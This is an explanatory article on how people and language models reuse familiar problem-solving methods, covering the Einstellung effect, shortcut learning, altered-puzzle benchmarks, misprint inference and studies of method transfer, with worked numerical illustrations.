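# Heuristic shortcuts in language-model reasoning: recasting unfamiliar problems as familiar ones

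## What it means to recast a problem as a familiar one

To recast a problem is to treat it as a problem, or a type of problem, that the solver already knows, and to reuse the known answer or method. People often do this, and so do large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Reusing a solution saves a lot of work, and it gives the right answer if the two problems match in everything that affects the answer, but otherwise the solver answers a different question from the one asked.

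A plane covers 1,200 kilometres in two hours with a tailwind and takes three hours to fly back against the same wind. Anyone who remembers school exercises about boats on rivers can find the wind's speed the same way. The plane travels at 600 kilometres an hour one way and 400 the other, and half the difference, 100 kilometres an hour, is the speed of the wind. The river method works here because wind affects a plane's speed as a current affects a boat's. People can recognise such problem types very quickly. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) describes an earlier experiment in which college students sorted algebra word problems into types, sometimes after reading only the first phrase. The words "a river steamer" might be enough for a student to expect a question about currents.

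Recasting a problem as a familiar one can fail. In the puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers, a pair of newborn rabbits matures in a month and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number the sum of the two before it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, changed the puzzle so that the rabbits were "permanently infertile", which means the population never grows. The model dismissed this reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be only "temporarily infertile", and went back to Fibonacci growth.

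The problem asked, meaning the one stated in the prompt, was about infertile rabbits. The model reused the solution to a familiar problem, Fibonacci's, which depends on the rabbits breeding. An applicability condition is a fact like this one, which must be true of the problem asked for the familiar solution to be correct. A recast is a harmful shortcut if an applicability condition fails and the answer is wrong as a result. The plane problem allows a valid recast because its conditions hold (the wind and the plane's own speed are the same both ways).

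### Why language models learn to recognise types

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with, typically, billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. In training, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody writes in a procedure for solving word problems. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) stress that this training aims directly only at predicting the next token. Other abilities, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, emerged from it without anyone designing them.

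A language model runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how much step-by-step work it can do before producing the next one. Problems that need more steps call for a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes on the way to its answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that the model can write down a partial result and base the next step on it, for as many steps as the problem needs. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the algorithm strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. In some schemes the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

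Both kinds of training favour recognising problem types. If the training text contains thousands of solved river problems, "upstream" and "downstream" help predict the algebra that follows, so a model that learns the connection predicts well. Rewarding correct answers also favours recognition, because an answer earns the same reward whether the model worked it out from scratch or spotted the type. Nwadike and colleagues offer a thought experiment. A model that has seen three grade-school maths problems of a certain style may need real multi-step work to solve the fourth, but after ten thousand, solving the next can come down to completing a pattern, something like muscle memory. They did not measure this, and the numbers are only there for intuition, but their reasoning about incentives seems right to me, because practice makes recognition easy and recognition is usually correct on ordinary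 problems.

### The four steps of a recast

A recast has four parts, and the plane problem contains all of them.

1. Notice a resemblance. A trip out with the wind and back against it looks like a trip downstream and back up.
2. Retrieve the familiar problem, here the boat on the river.
3. Reuse its answer or its method. The river method takes half the difference between the two speeds.
4. Translate the result back. The "current" becomes the wind, and the result answers the question about the wind.

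This analysis describes what a recast involves, but a model need not perform four separate operations in that order. Noticing and retrieving may well be a single event.

The steps help to locate an error. The infertile rabbits do resemble Fibonacci's, so recalling Fibonacci is reasonable. The error comes when the model reuses the growth rule for rabbits that cannot breed. A more recent case comes from *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level problems that spread their information over several images. One problem involved a cycloid, the curve traced by a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. According to the benchmark's error analysis, Google's Gemini-3-Pro matched the keyword "cycloid" to the standard case of a wheel rolling along a floor and did not account for a counter-clockwise arrow in the picture. The word alone seems to have determined which problem the model retrieved, though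 this is an interpretation of a single failed solution.

Two problems must match much more closely for a solver to reuse an answer than to reuse a method. If the plane problem had the same distances and times as a remembered river problem, a solver could copy the answer. If one of the times were different, the copied answer would be wrong, but the method would still work. If the wind changed between the two flights, the method would fail too. So a model that handles new numbers well has shown that it can reuse a method, but it may still apply that method to problems where it does not work.

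### What psychologists found about human solvers

Much of the vocabulary for this behaviour comes from research on people. The mathematician George Pólya recommended recasting problems deliberately, so that a student stuck on a geometry problem would look for an analogous one within geometry. He considered two things analogous only if they "agree in clearly definable relations of their respective parts".

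The psychologist Dedre Gentner turned that idea into a theory in *Structure‐Mapping* (1983). In her theory, an analogy pairs up the objects in two situations by the roles they play, whether or not they look alike. The plane corresponds to the boat, and the wind to the current. A solver can then carry over whatever else is known about the familiar case as a candidate inference. Gentner's later overview, *Analogy* (2025), divides the use of an analogy into retrieval, mapping and evaluation. Retrieval and mapping correspond roughly to the four steps of a recast. Evaluation adds a check that, among other things, the inferences don't contradict what the new problem states. The rabbit answer would fail this check because Fibonacci growth contradicts "permanently infertile".

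People are much better at using an analogy than at noticing one. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had participants read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads to it were mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so the general split the army into small groups that converged along different roads. Participants then tried to solve a medical problem. A doctor has rays that can destroy a tumour, but at that strength they also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays do nothing to the tumour. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Participants tended to find this solution when given a hint to use the story, but far fewer found it without the hint.

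The fortress and the tumour also show that a useful analogy need not be perfect. The mines in the story threaten the army, but the rays in the hospital threaten the tissue around the tumour. Gick and Holyoak point out that the army and the rays play different roles here, and that the mismatch disappears if both problems are described slightly more abstractly, as ones where a direct attack at full strength is not possible. Seeing more than one example may help a solver reach this more abstract level, and Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) discuss how it may lead a person to form a general rule, or schema, that transfers better than the examples themselves. An optimistic view is that a model also forms such schemas from ten thousand word problems.

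People tend to recall examples that share surface features with the current problem, such as wording, names, setting and numbers. These features are distinct from the problem's structure, which is the relations that determine which methods work and what the answer is. Gentner describes an experiment in which participants had to argue for a course of action by analogy, in scenarios that paralleled films they had seen. When the scenario also looked like the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. Retrieval by surface features can be sensible because in ordinary life things that look alike often work alike.

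Experts rely more on a problem's structure when judging which problems are alike. Chi and colleagues asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates grouped problems by what they depicted, such as blocks on inclined planes or rotating objects. The doctoral students grouped them by the law that solved them, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, and took longer over the first sort (18 minutes against 12).

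A second set of 20 problems varied the objects and the laws separately, and included two that differed only in the question asked but needed different laws. One novice filed two problems under conservation of energy because their text mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. The word acted as a cue, a salient feature that favours one answer whether or not it is right. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts relied mostly on structure when judging whether two problems had similar solutions, but surface similarity still clearly hurt their performance.

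Two problems can have the "same structure" in more than one sense. Wu and Ismaili (2026), in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, contrast a strict definition with a looser one now common in physics teaching. The strict definition requires every successive situation in one problem to have a counterpart in the other, while the looser one requires only that both problems need the same core concepts or principles. Two energy-conservation problems can match in the looser sense and still need quite different equations, so a match of this kind gives a solver a starting point but little else.

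### The Einstellung effect

Abraham Luchins ran the best-known experiments on harmful habit, published from 1942. Participants had three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and had to measure out a given amount of water. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a goal of 100, the solution is to fill B, then pour off A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same formula, B − A − 2C, solved several practice problems in a row. The "critical" problems that followed also had a much shorter solution. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a goal of 18, the formula works, but so does adding A and C. People who had practised the formula often kept using it, while those without the practice used the short method. Luchins called this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a setting or an attitude. Psychologists also use the term "mental set".

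In an "extinction" problem, the formula fails. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness and rigidity, lists one with jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a goal of 6. The formula gives 9, while the correct solution is A − C, or 14 − 8.

Luchins believed that practice beyond one problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by randomly assigning 81 undergraduates to 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. Everyone then solved two critical problems, an extinction problem, and two more critical problems.

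| Practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both early critical problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both later critical problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

The groups averaged only 13 or 14 people, so single figures vary a lot by chance, but the overall trend is clear and Luchins was wrong about practice. The rows measure different things. On the early critical problems, 79 of the 81 participants got both answers right, so the habit only added effort. It kept them from the answer only on the extinction problem, where the harm appeared after 20 or more practice problems. The extinction problem is the closer parallel to the infertile rabbits.

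The term had reached language-model research by the time of *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023), which used word-grouping puzzles from the British quiz show Only Connect. Using the term does not show that the same thing happens in a model. Luchins's participants formed their habit within the session, while a model acquires most of its habits in training. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tried to create the habit within the prompt. They gave three models sums with a repeated number that can be ignored, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, and sums without one, in either order. Earlier examples mostly raised accuracy and did not change the number of steps, which is not what a mental set would produce. The researchers still interpreted the longer solutions that followed a request for a chain of thought as a mental set, but such a request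 lengthens solutions whatever the model's habits. The study also had only six problems per condition, too few to settle much. Hagendorff and colleagues warn that a behaviour is evidence of a psychological trait only if the experiment has controls that rule out other explanations.

### Memorisation, leaked questions and distraction

Three other behaviours can look like recasting. One is verbatim memorisation, which Nwadike and colleagues define as the near-exact reproduction of a sequence of training tokens. It typically persists only when the wording changes slightly, whereas recasting can persist even when the wording changes completely, as when the river method is applied to a plane instead of a boat.

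Test questions have leaked when they, or near-copies of them, were in the model's training data. A leak can raise the model's score by letting it recall answers. It can also supply a familiar problem for later recasting, so that the model answers an edited version of a question as if it were the original.

In a harmful shortcut, the model neglects a detail that bears on the answer. The rabbits' infertility determines the answer to the puzzle, but the model mistakenly explained it away. Distraction by irrelevant text is a different error, in which someone adds a sentence that has no bearing on the answer and the model uses it in the solution.

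## When a recast is valid and when skipping the check pays

A recast is valid if the familiar problem's answer, translated back, correctly answers the original problem. Let x be the original problem, T(x) the familiar problem that replaces it, S the method for solving the familiar problem, and B the rule for translating its answer back. The recast is valid for x if B(S(T(x))) is the correct answer to x. In the plane problem, T replaces the wind with a current, S is the river method, and B turns the current back into wind.

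A solver can satisfy this equation once by luck. For example, the median of a list is the middle number after sorting, but someone who forgets to sort 4, 9, 5, 2, 7 and takes the middle number still gets the right answer, 5. To rule out luck, the equation has to hold for every problem that meets the applicability conditions, and the problem being solved has to meet them.

### Reductions and heuristics

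Computer scientists can often prove that a recast is valid, and they call such a recast a reduction. Sedgewick and Wayne teach in *Reductions* that problem X reduces to problem Y if an algorithm that solves Y can help solve X. *CPSC 327* (2025), a university algorithms course, lists three steps for a reduction, which correspond to T, S and B. The total time is the time to solve Y plus the time for the two translations. Finding the median of N numbers by sorting takes roughly N log N steps to sort the list and one more to pick out the middle.

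A proof that a recast works covers only problems that meet the proof's conditions. Suppose a program can find the cheapest route only on maps where all the roads are one-way. Replacing each two-way road with two one-way roads, one in each direction, lets the program handle ordinary maps. Sedgewick and Wayne prove that this works as long as no road has a negative cost, meaning that driving it earns money. Their counterexample has two roads in a row, one costing 7 and the next −4, so the trip costs 3. After the replacement, a route can go back and forth over the second road and lower its total by 8 on every round trip, so there is no cheapest route.

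A valid recast needs no surface resemblance. The same lecture turns the question of whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero into a question about geometry. Each number a becomes the point (a, a³), and three different numbers add up to zero exactly when their points lie on a straight line. For example, −3, 2 and 1 add up to zero, and the points (−3, −27), (2, 8) and (1, 1) lie on one line. The numbers must be different because a repeated number gives the same point twice. With 1, 1 and 5, there are only two distinct points, so they lie on a line even though the sum is 7.

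A heuristic is a rule that usually works but, unlike a reduction, comes without a proof. Pólya recommended looking for analogous problems, but Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recount in *Homo Heuristicus* that he thought heuristics were indispensable for finding a proof and analysis was necessary for checking it. A model that treats a problem as a river problem because it contains the word "upstream" is using a heuristic. The model may well be right, but it has assumed that the river method applies, which a reduction would prove.

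### Shortcut learning

On ordinary problems, an unproved rule can look as good as a proved one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so nothing indicated that shape, rather than location, was the intended feature. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers controlled for location, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify by location instead of shape.

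The infertile rabbits differ slightly from the star example because Fibonacci's rule does solve the puzzle for rabbits that breed, whereas location has nothing to do with being a star. If the model learned a shortcut here, it was probably a rule about when to use Fibonacci, such as "when the puzzle mentions rabbit pairs and months", which would work on nearly every rabbit puzzle in the training text. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for a rule that covers many cases and may get most of them right, whereas a harmful shortcut in a recast is a single application that goes wrong.

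Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, found very large gaps of this kind in older language models. The models had to decide whether one sentence implied another. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. This fails for "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited", which does not imply that the student waited. LLaMA2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, was right on 95.9% of the pairs where the shortcut gives the correct answer and on 0.8% of those where it doesn't.

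A gap like this does not prove that a model uses that particular rule. Given a few worked examples, ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% and 0%, but it scored the same on two other sets that tested different rules. On an ordinary three-way test it scored 35.6%, about what it would get by always answering that the first sentence implies the second.

### An illustrative calculation

Using a rule without checking it can still be a good policy. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 95% of the problems that look like a familiar one share its solution, and the other 5% have been altered so that the solution is wrong. Reusing the familiar solution every time then gives the right answer 95% of the time. If solving each problem afresh is right only 85% of the time, whether or not the problem was altered, reusing the solution gives more right answers overall.

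A model that always reuses the solution then gets every altered problem wrong but still scores 95% overall, compared with 85% for a model that solves every problem from scratch.

A third policy is to check the applicability conditions first and solve afresh if one seems to fail. Suppose the check catches 80% of the altered problems and wrongly flags 2% of the matching ones. Out of 1,000 problems, 950 match. The check wrongly flags 19 of these, and the model still solves about 16 of them afresh. It gets the other 931 right by reuse. The check also flags 40 of the 50 altered problems, and the model solves 34 of them. The total is about 981 correct answers, or 98.1%.

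The best policy depends on how common altered problems are:

| Share of altered problems | Reuse unchecked | Solve all afresh | Check, then reuse or solve afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 85% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 95% | 85% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 83.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 85% | 68% |

Simple algebra gives the break-even points. Let p be the share of altered problems, a the accuracy of solving from scratch, d the share of altered problems that the check detects, and f the check's false-alarm rate.

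- Unchecked reuse scores 1 − p, so it beats solving everything afresh if 1 − p > a. With these numbers, that holds as long as fewer than 15% of the problems are altered.
- Adding the check gains p·d·a, from altered problems that the model now solves, and loses (1 − p)·f·(1 − a), from false alarms on problems that it then gets wrong. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.44%. If fewer than about 1 problem in 228 is altered, the check makes accuracy worse.
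- Compared with solving everything afresh, the check gains (1 − p)·(1 − f)·(1 − a) and loses p·(1 − d)·a. Solving everything afresh becomes the better policy when more than about 46% of the problems are altered.

If 5% of the problems are altered, the check would still improve accuracy with a false-alarm rate of up to about 24%.

The analysis so far has ignored the tokens the check uses. Suppose the check takes 100 tokens, solving afresh takes 1,000, and reuse takes hardly any. The check flags 5.9% of the problems, so the policy uses about 100 + 59 = 159 extra tokens per problem. It adds about 3.1 correct answers per hundred problems, so each additional correct answer takes roughly 5,100 tokens. If only 1% of the problems were altered, that figure would rise to about 33,000. Using that many tokens may be excessive for a chatbot answering trivia but easily justified for one calculating a drug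 dose.

The least realistic assumption is probably that a model solving afresh is equally accurate on both kinds of problem. Altered puzzles are often much easier than the originals, as with rabbits that never breed. A model solving them afresh might get nearly all of them right, which would make the check worth more than it is here.

### Does saving effort explain the habit?

Psychologists have used the same kind of trade-off to explain why people rely on heuristics. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) define the best heuristic for a situation as the one that maximises the expected value of its result minus the expected value of the time and mental resources it uses. On this view, a rule that sometimes fails can be the rational choice, because the effort needed to prevent the failures is more useful elsewhere.

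People need not do this calculation for every problem. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, learning and cognitive development have mostly settled the choice in advance, so a person can use a simple rule without discovering it on the spot. This matters for altered puzzles, because a habit that suits the problems someone usually meets can fail on the ones an experimenter picks. Lieder and Griffiths cite earlier work that attributes several biases to the difference between laboratory tasks and the environment to which people's strategies are adapted. They also say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

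Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate, even if thinking takes no effort. They therefore reject the view that heuristics are a compromise between accuracy and effort. Their main example is "take-the-best", a rule for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. The rule checks cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, from most to least reliable and stops at the first one that distinguishes the two cities. Across 20 studies, take-the-best predicted more accurately than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights all the cues, although it looked up an average of only 2.4 cues against 7.7. Regression did worse because it fitted accidental patterns in the data it had already seen. Decision theorists who heard about the comparison in talks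 had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

The illustrative calculation contains two effects of this sort. Unchecked reuse beats solving afresh, even when effort is ignored, because fresh solutions contain more mistakes. And if altered problems are rare enough, checking lowers accuracy even when the check takes no effort. Take-the-best does well because the extra cues it ignores are noisy. That argument does not justify ignoring a condition that the problem states outright, such as "permanently infertile", because such a condition is not noisy.

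It is also unclear how well a theory about saving effort applies to language models. Reusing a solution can save tokens. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Break the Chain* that prompts encouraging shortcuts kept models of the GPT-3.5 generation accurate on many standard tests and used far fewer tokens than a chain of thought. However, training that rewards only the final answer gives a model no direct incentive to be brief. And the model that got the rabbits wrong did the check but came to the wrong conclusion, so its error did not come from skipping the check to save effort. The resource-rational account fits better when a model answers at once and never mentions the condition.

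### What a test of altered problems can measure

The expected number of harmful shortcuts in use depends on how often altered problems come up and how often the model fails on them. A test made only of altered problems measures the failure rate, so its score is the same whether such problems are common or rare in use. If a model fails on 60% of the test and altered problems make up 5% of what users ask, the expected number of wrong answers of this kind is 300 per 10,000 questions. If altered problems make up 0.1%, it is 6 per 10,000.

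Researchers often choose the altered problems because models fail on them, which makes the score even harder to interpret. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes instructions for writing "unpuzzles", well-known puzzles with a small edit that makes them trivial. Writers must check that large models still give the original answer, which is now wrong. This is a sensible way to find examples of a failure, but it excludes edits that the models handled well. Geirhos and colleagues even require a good test to be one that most current models struggle with, because there are too many uninteresting tests to run them all.

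A test set can also contain only problems where a shortcut works. Ding and colleagues built one with 449 problems, each of which also has a longer solution. High scores on it would show that models can use working shortcuts, but not whether they notice when a shortcut fails.

Yuan and colleagues' results show that the benefit of a chain of thought depends on the mix of problems. When they asked LLaMA2-Chat-13B for one, its accuracy rose from 0.8% to 41.7% on the pairs where the clause rule fails, but fell from 95.9% to 53.9% on the pairs where the rule works. The test contains equal numbers of both, so the average was about 48% either way. If the rule failed in only 5% of cases, the model would score about 91% without the chain of thought and 53% with it. Someone who looked only at the failing pairs would see a great improvement. Paired tests avoid this mistake because they include the original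 of each altered problem. LLaMA2-Chat-13B is weak by current standards, and a better model might not have lost so much on the pairs where the rule works.

A high failure rate on altered problems still matters. The 5% in the calculation is an average over some population of users, and a particular user may be far from it. A teacher who edits textbook problems so that students can't copy the answers will send a model almost only altered problems.

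### Could the difference be a misprint?

One good reason to answer the famous problem is that a prompt differing from it by a single word may contain a mistake, and the user may want the usual answer. People often make corrections like this. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes an experiment in which listeners heard sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter" and often understood them as "to the daughter". A strong foreign accent made this more likely when one edit would repair the sentence, but not when the repair needed two.

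Psycholinguists explain such corrections with Bayes' rule. The formula in *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* is

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(perceived | intended) × P(intended).

A reader should weigh how likely someone is to mean a given sentence against how likely that sentence is to end up written as the one on the page.

Suppose 100,000 people send a model something very close to a famous puzzle. Of these, 99,000 want the original and 1,000 want a particular altered version. If one in 1,000 of those who want the original types the altered version by mistake, and everyone who wants the altered version types it correctly, then 99 people send the altered text by mistake and 1,000 send it on purpose. The chance that an altered text is a mistake is therefore 99 / 1,099, or 9%. So even though 99% of people want the original, the model should answer the altered question as written,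 perhaps adding a line about the usual version.

Correcting the text is reasonable if hardly anyone would mean it literally or if the slip is very common. The table compares three cases, again with invented numbers.

| Text received | Share who want this version | Chance of this slip by the others | Chance that it is a misprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plane flies back 1,200 km in "three minutes" | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
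| A one-word change that makes a sensible new puzzle | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| The rabbits are "permanently infertile" | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

A plane that takes three minutes to make the trip would be flying at 24,000 kilometres an hour, so the writer almost certainly meant three hours. The phrase "permanently infertile", however, is almost certainly deliberate.

An explicit statement by the user should override the correction in nearly every case. Suppose the user adds, "This is not the usual version." Perhaps one in ten people who want an altered puzzle would write this, but only one in 10,000 of those who want the original. The sentence therefore divides the odds of a misprint by 1,000. The 9% in the second row drops to about 0.01%. Even the 99% for the three-minute flight drops to about 9%, so a model should accept that the plane is very fast.

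The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of slips. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) estimates how likely people are to mean various sentences from the probabilities that GPT-2, a small language model, gives them. It assumes that the likelihood of a slip falls exponentially with the number of edits, so each edit multiplies the likelihood by about 0.37. This may be fine for ranking possible repairs of a nonsensical sentence. But if a solver used 0.37 as the relative likelihood of a slip in a famous puzzle, and 99% of people wanted the original, it would favour the original by about 36 to 1 and would "correct" almost every altered puzzle. A model that had seen the famous wording thousands of times could make the same mistake if it underestimated how carefully people type.

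Human behaviour doesn't clearly show what is rational here either. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* notes that researchers still disagree about why people give non-literal readings. Some think people misinterpret the sentence, while others think they understand it correctly and go wrong afterwards because of the task. People also misread grammatical sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man", saying that the dog did the biting.

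It is therefore reasonable for a model to treat some one-word changes as misprints, but not conditions that a user has clearly stated. Reasoning models sometimes treat even such conditions as typos, which Jang and colleagues call "Input Distrust".

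## Evidence that models carry methods between problems

When a model answers an ordinary problem correctly, it may have remembered the answer, reused a method from similar problems, or worked out something new. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by tracing answers back to the training text, and by training models on one kind of problem and testing them on another.

### Procedures in the training data

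Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents that influenced individual answers. They could have tested a document's influence by removing it, retraining the model and checking whether the answer became less likely, but doing this for 5 million documents would take too much computation. They instead used influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how the probability of an answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training. They applied it to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions on two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines or linear equations.

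The models drew facts and methods from different kinds of documents. For factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, the answer often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger). For maths questions it almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although the questions used different numbers. For most slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included several with a procedure for finding a slope, in code or in formulas.

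This fits the idea that the models learned a method for slopes and reused it, but the evidence has some gaps. The 5 million documents are only a sample of the training text, so the search may have missed influential ones. The researchers also chose tasks that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. Ruis and colleagues point out that they studied transfer only within a single type of task. A slope problem with new numbers is easy to recast because it still looks like a slope problem.

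### Training on the method or on the topic

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, tested a harder case. They asked whether a model that has to solve probability problems, for example, would gain more from practising on other probability problems that need a different method or on problems about another topic that need the same method.

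Their first experiment used two methods. Invariant reasoning means finding a quantity that stays the same while other things change. For example, if someone writes the numbers from 1 to 10 on a board and keeps replacing two of them with their sum, the total stays 55, so the last number left is 55. Double counting means counting the same thing in two ways. If each of eight people shakes hands with three others, adding up everyone's handshakes gives 24, but this counts each handshake twice, so there were 12 handshakes.

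Combining the two methods, invariants and double counting, with two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), gave four groups of 500 problems each. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model on 450 worked solutions from one group and tested it on groups it had not seen. For the test on probability problems with invariants, for example, the same-method copy had trained on combinatorics problems with invariants, and the same-topic copy on probability problems with double counting. Each group was the test once, so each also served once as same-method training and once as same-topic training. If one group had better examples, its advantage would therefore cancel out of the average.

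Across five small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, practising the same method beat practising the same topic by an average of 10.8 percentage points (range 8.2 to 16.2). A second experiment, with 800 problems, crossed number theory and geometry with two other methods: counting the complement (counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them from the total) and the pigeonhole principle (if there are more items than boxes, some box holds at least two). The average advantage was 14.3 points. Practising the same method gave better results in all 40 comparisons, one for each model and test group.

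The first experiment's results for Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the five models before training, were:

| Test group | Before training | After practising the same method | After practising the same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, invariants | 28.4% | 37.3% | 21.9% |
| Probability, double counting | 45.2% | 44.9% | 38.5% |
| Combinatorics, invariants | 28.8% | 50.8% | 22.9% |
| Combinatorics, double counting | 28.0% | 37.1% | 22.0% |

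Training on problems from the same topic made Qwen worse in every group. The other four models scored between 0% and 4% before training, and Goudarzi and colleagues warn that such low scores may partly reflect the answer format or the prompt. But both kinds of training taught the format, so the format can't easily explain why their results differed. Increasing the number of examples from 150 to 450 raised the average gain across the five models from 9.7 to 13.3 points when the examples shared a method, but the gain from same-topic examples fell slightly, from 2.2 to 1.9.

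The same-topic problems were more like the test problems than the same-method problems were, both in wording and in numerical representations of their meaning, so surface resemblance doesn't explain the result. In the second experiment, the average similarity in meaning to the closest training problem was 0.727 for same-topic problems and 0.544 for same-method problems.

These results have several limitations. A language model wrote all the problems, and the researchers kept only those it naturally solved by the intended method, so the set is tidier than real mathematics. They compared the problem statements but not the answers, and problems that need the same method may have similar answers (pigeonhole answers are often one more than a multiple of something). The experiment also used fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), so it doesn't show what a much larger model does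 with a problem given in a prompt. Every test problem also suited the method that the same-method copy had just been trained on, so, as with Ding and colleagues' problem set, good results don't show that a model can identify when to use the method.

### The dispute over analogies

Analogy puzzles can test transfer without any extra training. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, did as well as college students or better on several kinds of analogy. One kind used strings of letters: if abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to? (The answer is ijkm.)

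Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that such puzzles were too similar to the training text, so they wrote counterfactual versions with a shuffled alphabet, which the prompt spelled out. If the alphabet begins g, c, q, a, k, the same rule changes gcqa to gcqk. People still did well on these puzzles, but the GPT models did much worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new puzzles also required counting along an unfamiliar list, which the models were bad at, and that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved them.

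Both sides gave plausible explanations for the lower score on the shuffled alphabet. The model may only know what "next" means in the ordinary alphabet, or it may understand the rule but lose its place in the list. The code results favour the second explanation for GPT-4, though people don't need code to solve these problems. These models are now very old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

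More recent work tests whether models use analogies without being told to. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, gave 50 research problems to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. When asked directly for solutions, the models kept proposing obvious ones, such as using the program AlphaFold to predict how proteins fold. Between 1.6% and 8.8% of the proposals were novel, depending on the model. Asking for solutions from other fields raised the novel share to between 21.6% and 37.9%.

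The share rose to between 50.4% and 68.8% when the models first wrote out an analogy, matching the objects in the two fields and listing the relations they shared, much as Gentner's theory describes. One analogy compared an implant that releases a cancer drug to a leaking underground tank. It matched the drug to the contaminant and the healthy tissue to protected water, which suggested using a groundwater model to predict where the drug would go.

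A language model judged the novelty, but human raters also found the analogy-based proposal more novel than one from the plain search of other fields 78% of the time. They considered it a reasonable approach 67% of the time. A novel recast may still be invalid. Shen and colleagues implemented proposals for four biomedical problems and reported improvements on each, which is stronger evidence than the ratings that the borrowed methods worked in those cases.

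### Sound shortcuts that models miss

Besides taking harmful shortcuts, models can also miss valid ones. For example, 98 × 34 is easier to calculate as 100 × 34 minus 2 × 34, which gives 3,332. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on multiple-choice problems of this kind and on matching problems where the shortcut was weaker or absent.

When prompted to use ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the models used a shortcut in only 20% to 39% of their answers to four-digit problems that had a good one. When prompted to rely on intuition, number sense and estimation, without any particular trick being named, they used one in 68% to 86%. The models could evidently use the shortcuts but didn't by default. Even without the special prompt, they used shortcuts more often as the calculations became more laborious, reaching 37% to 59% with 16-digit numbers.

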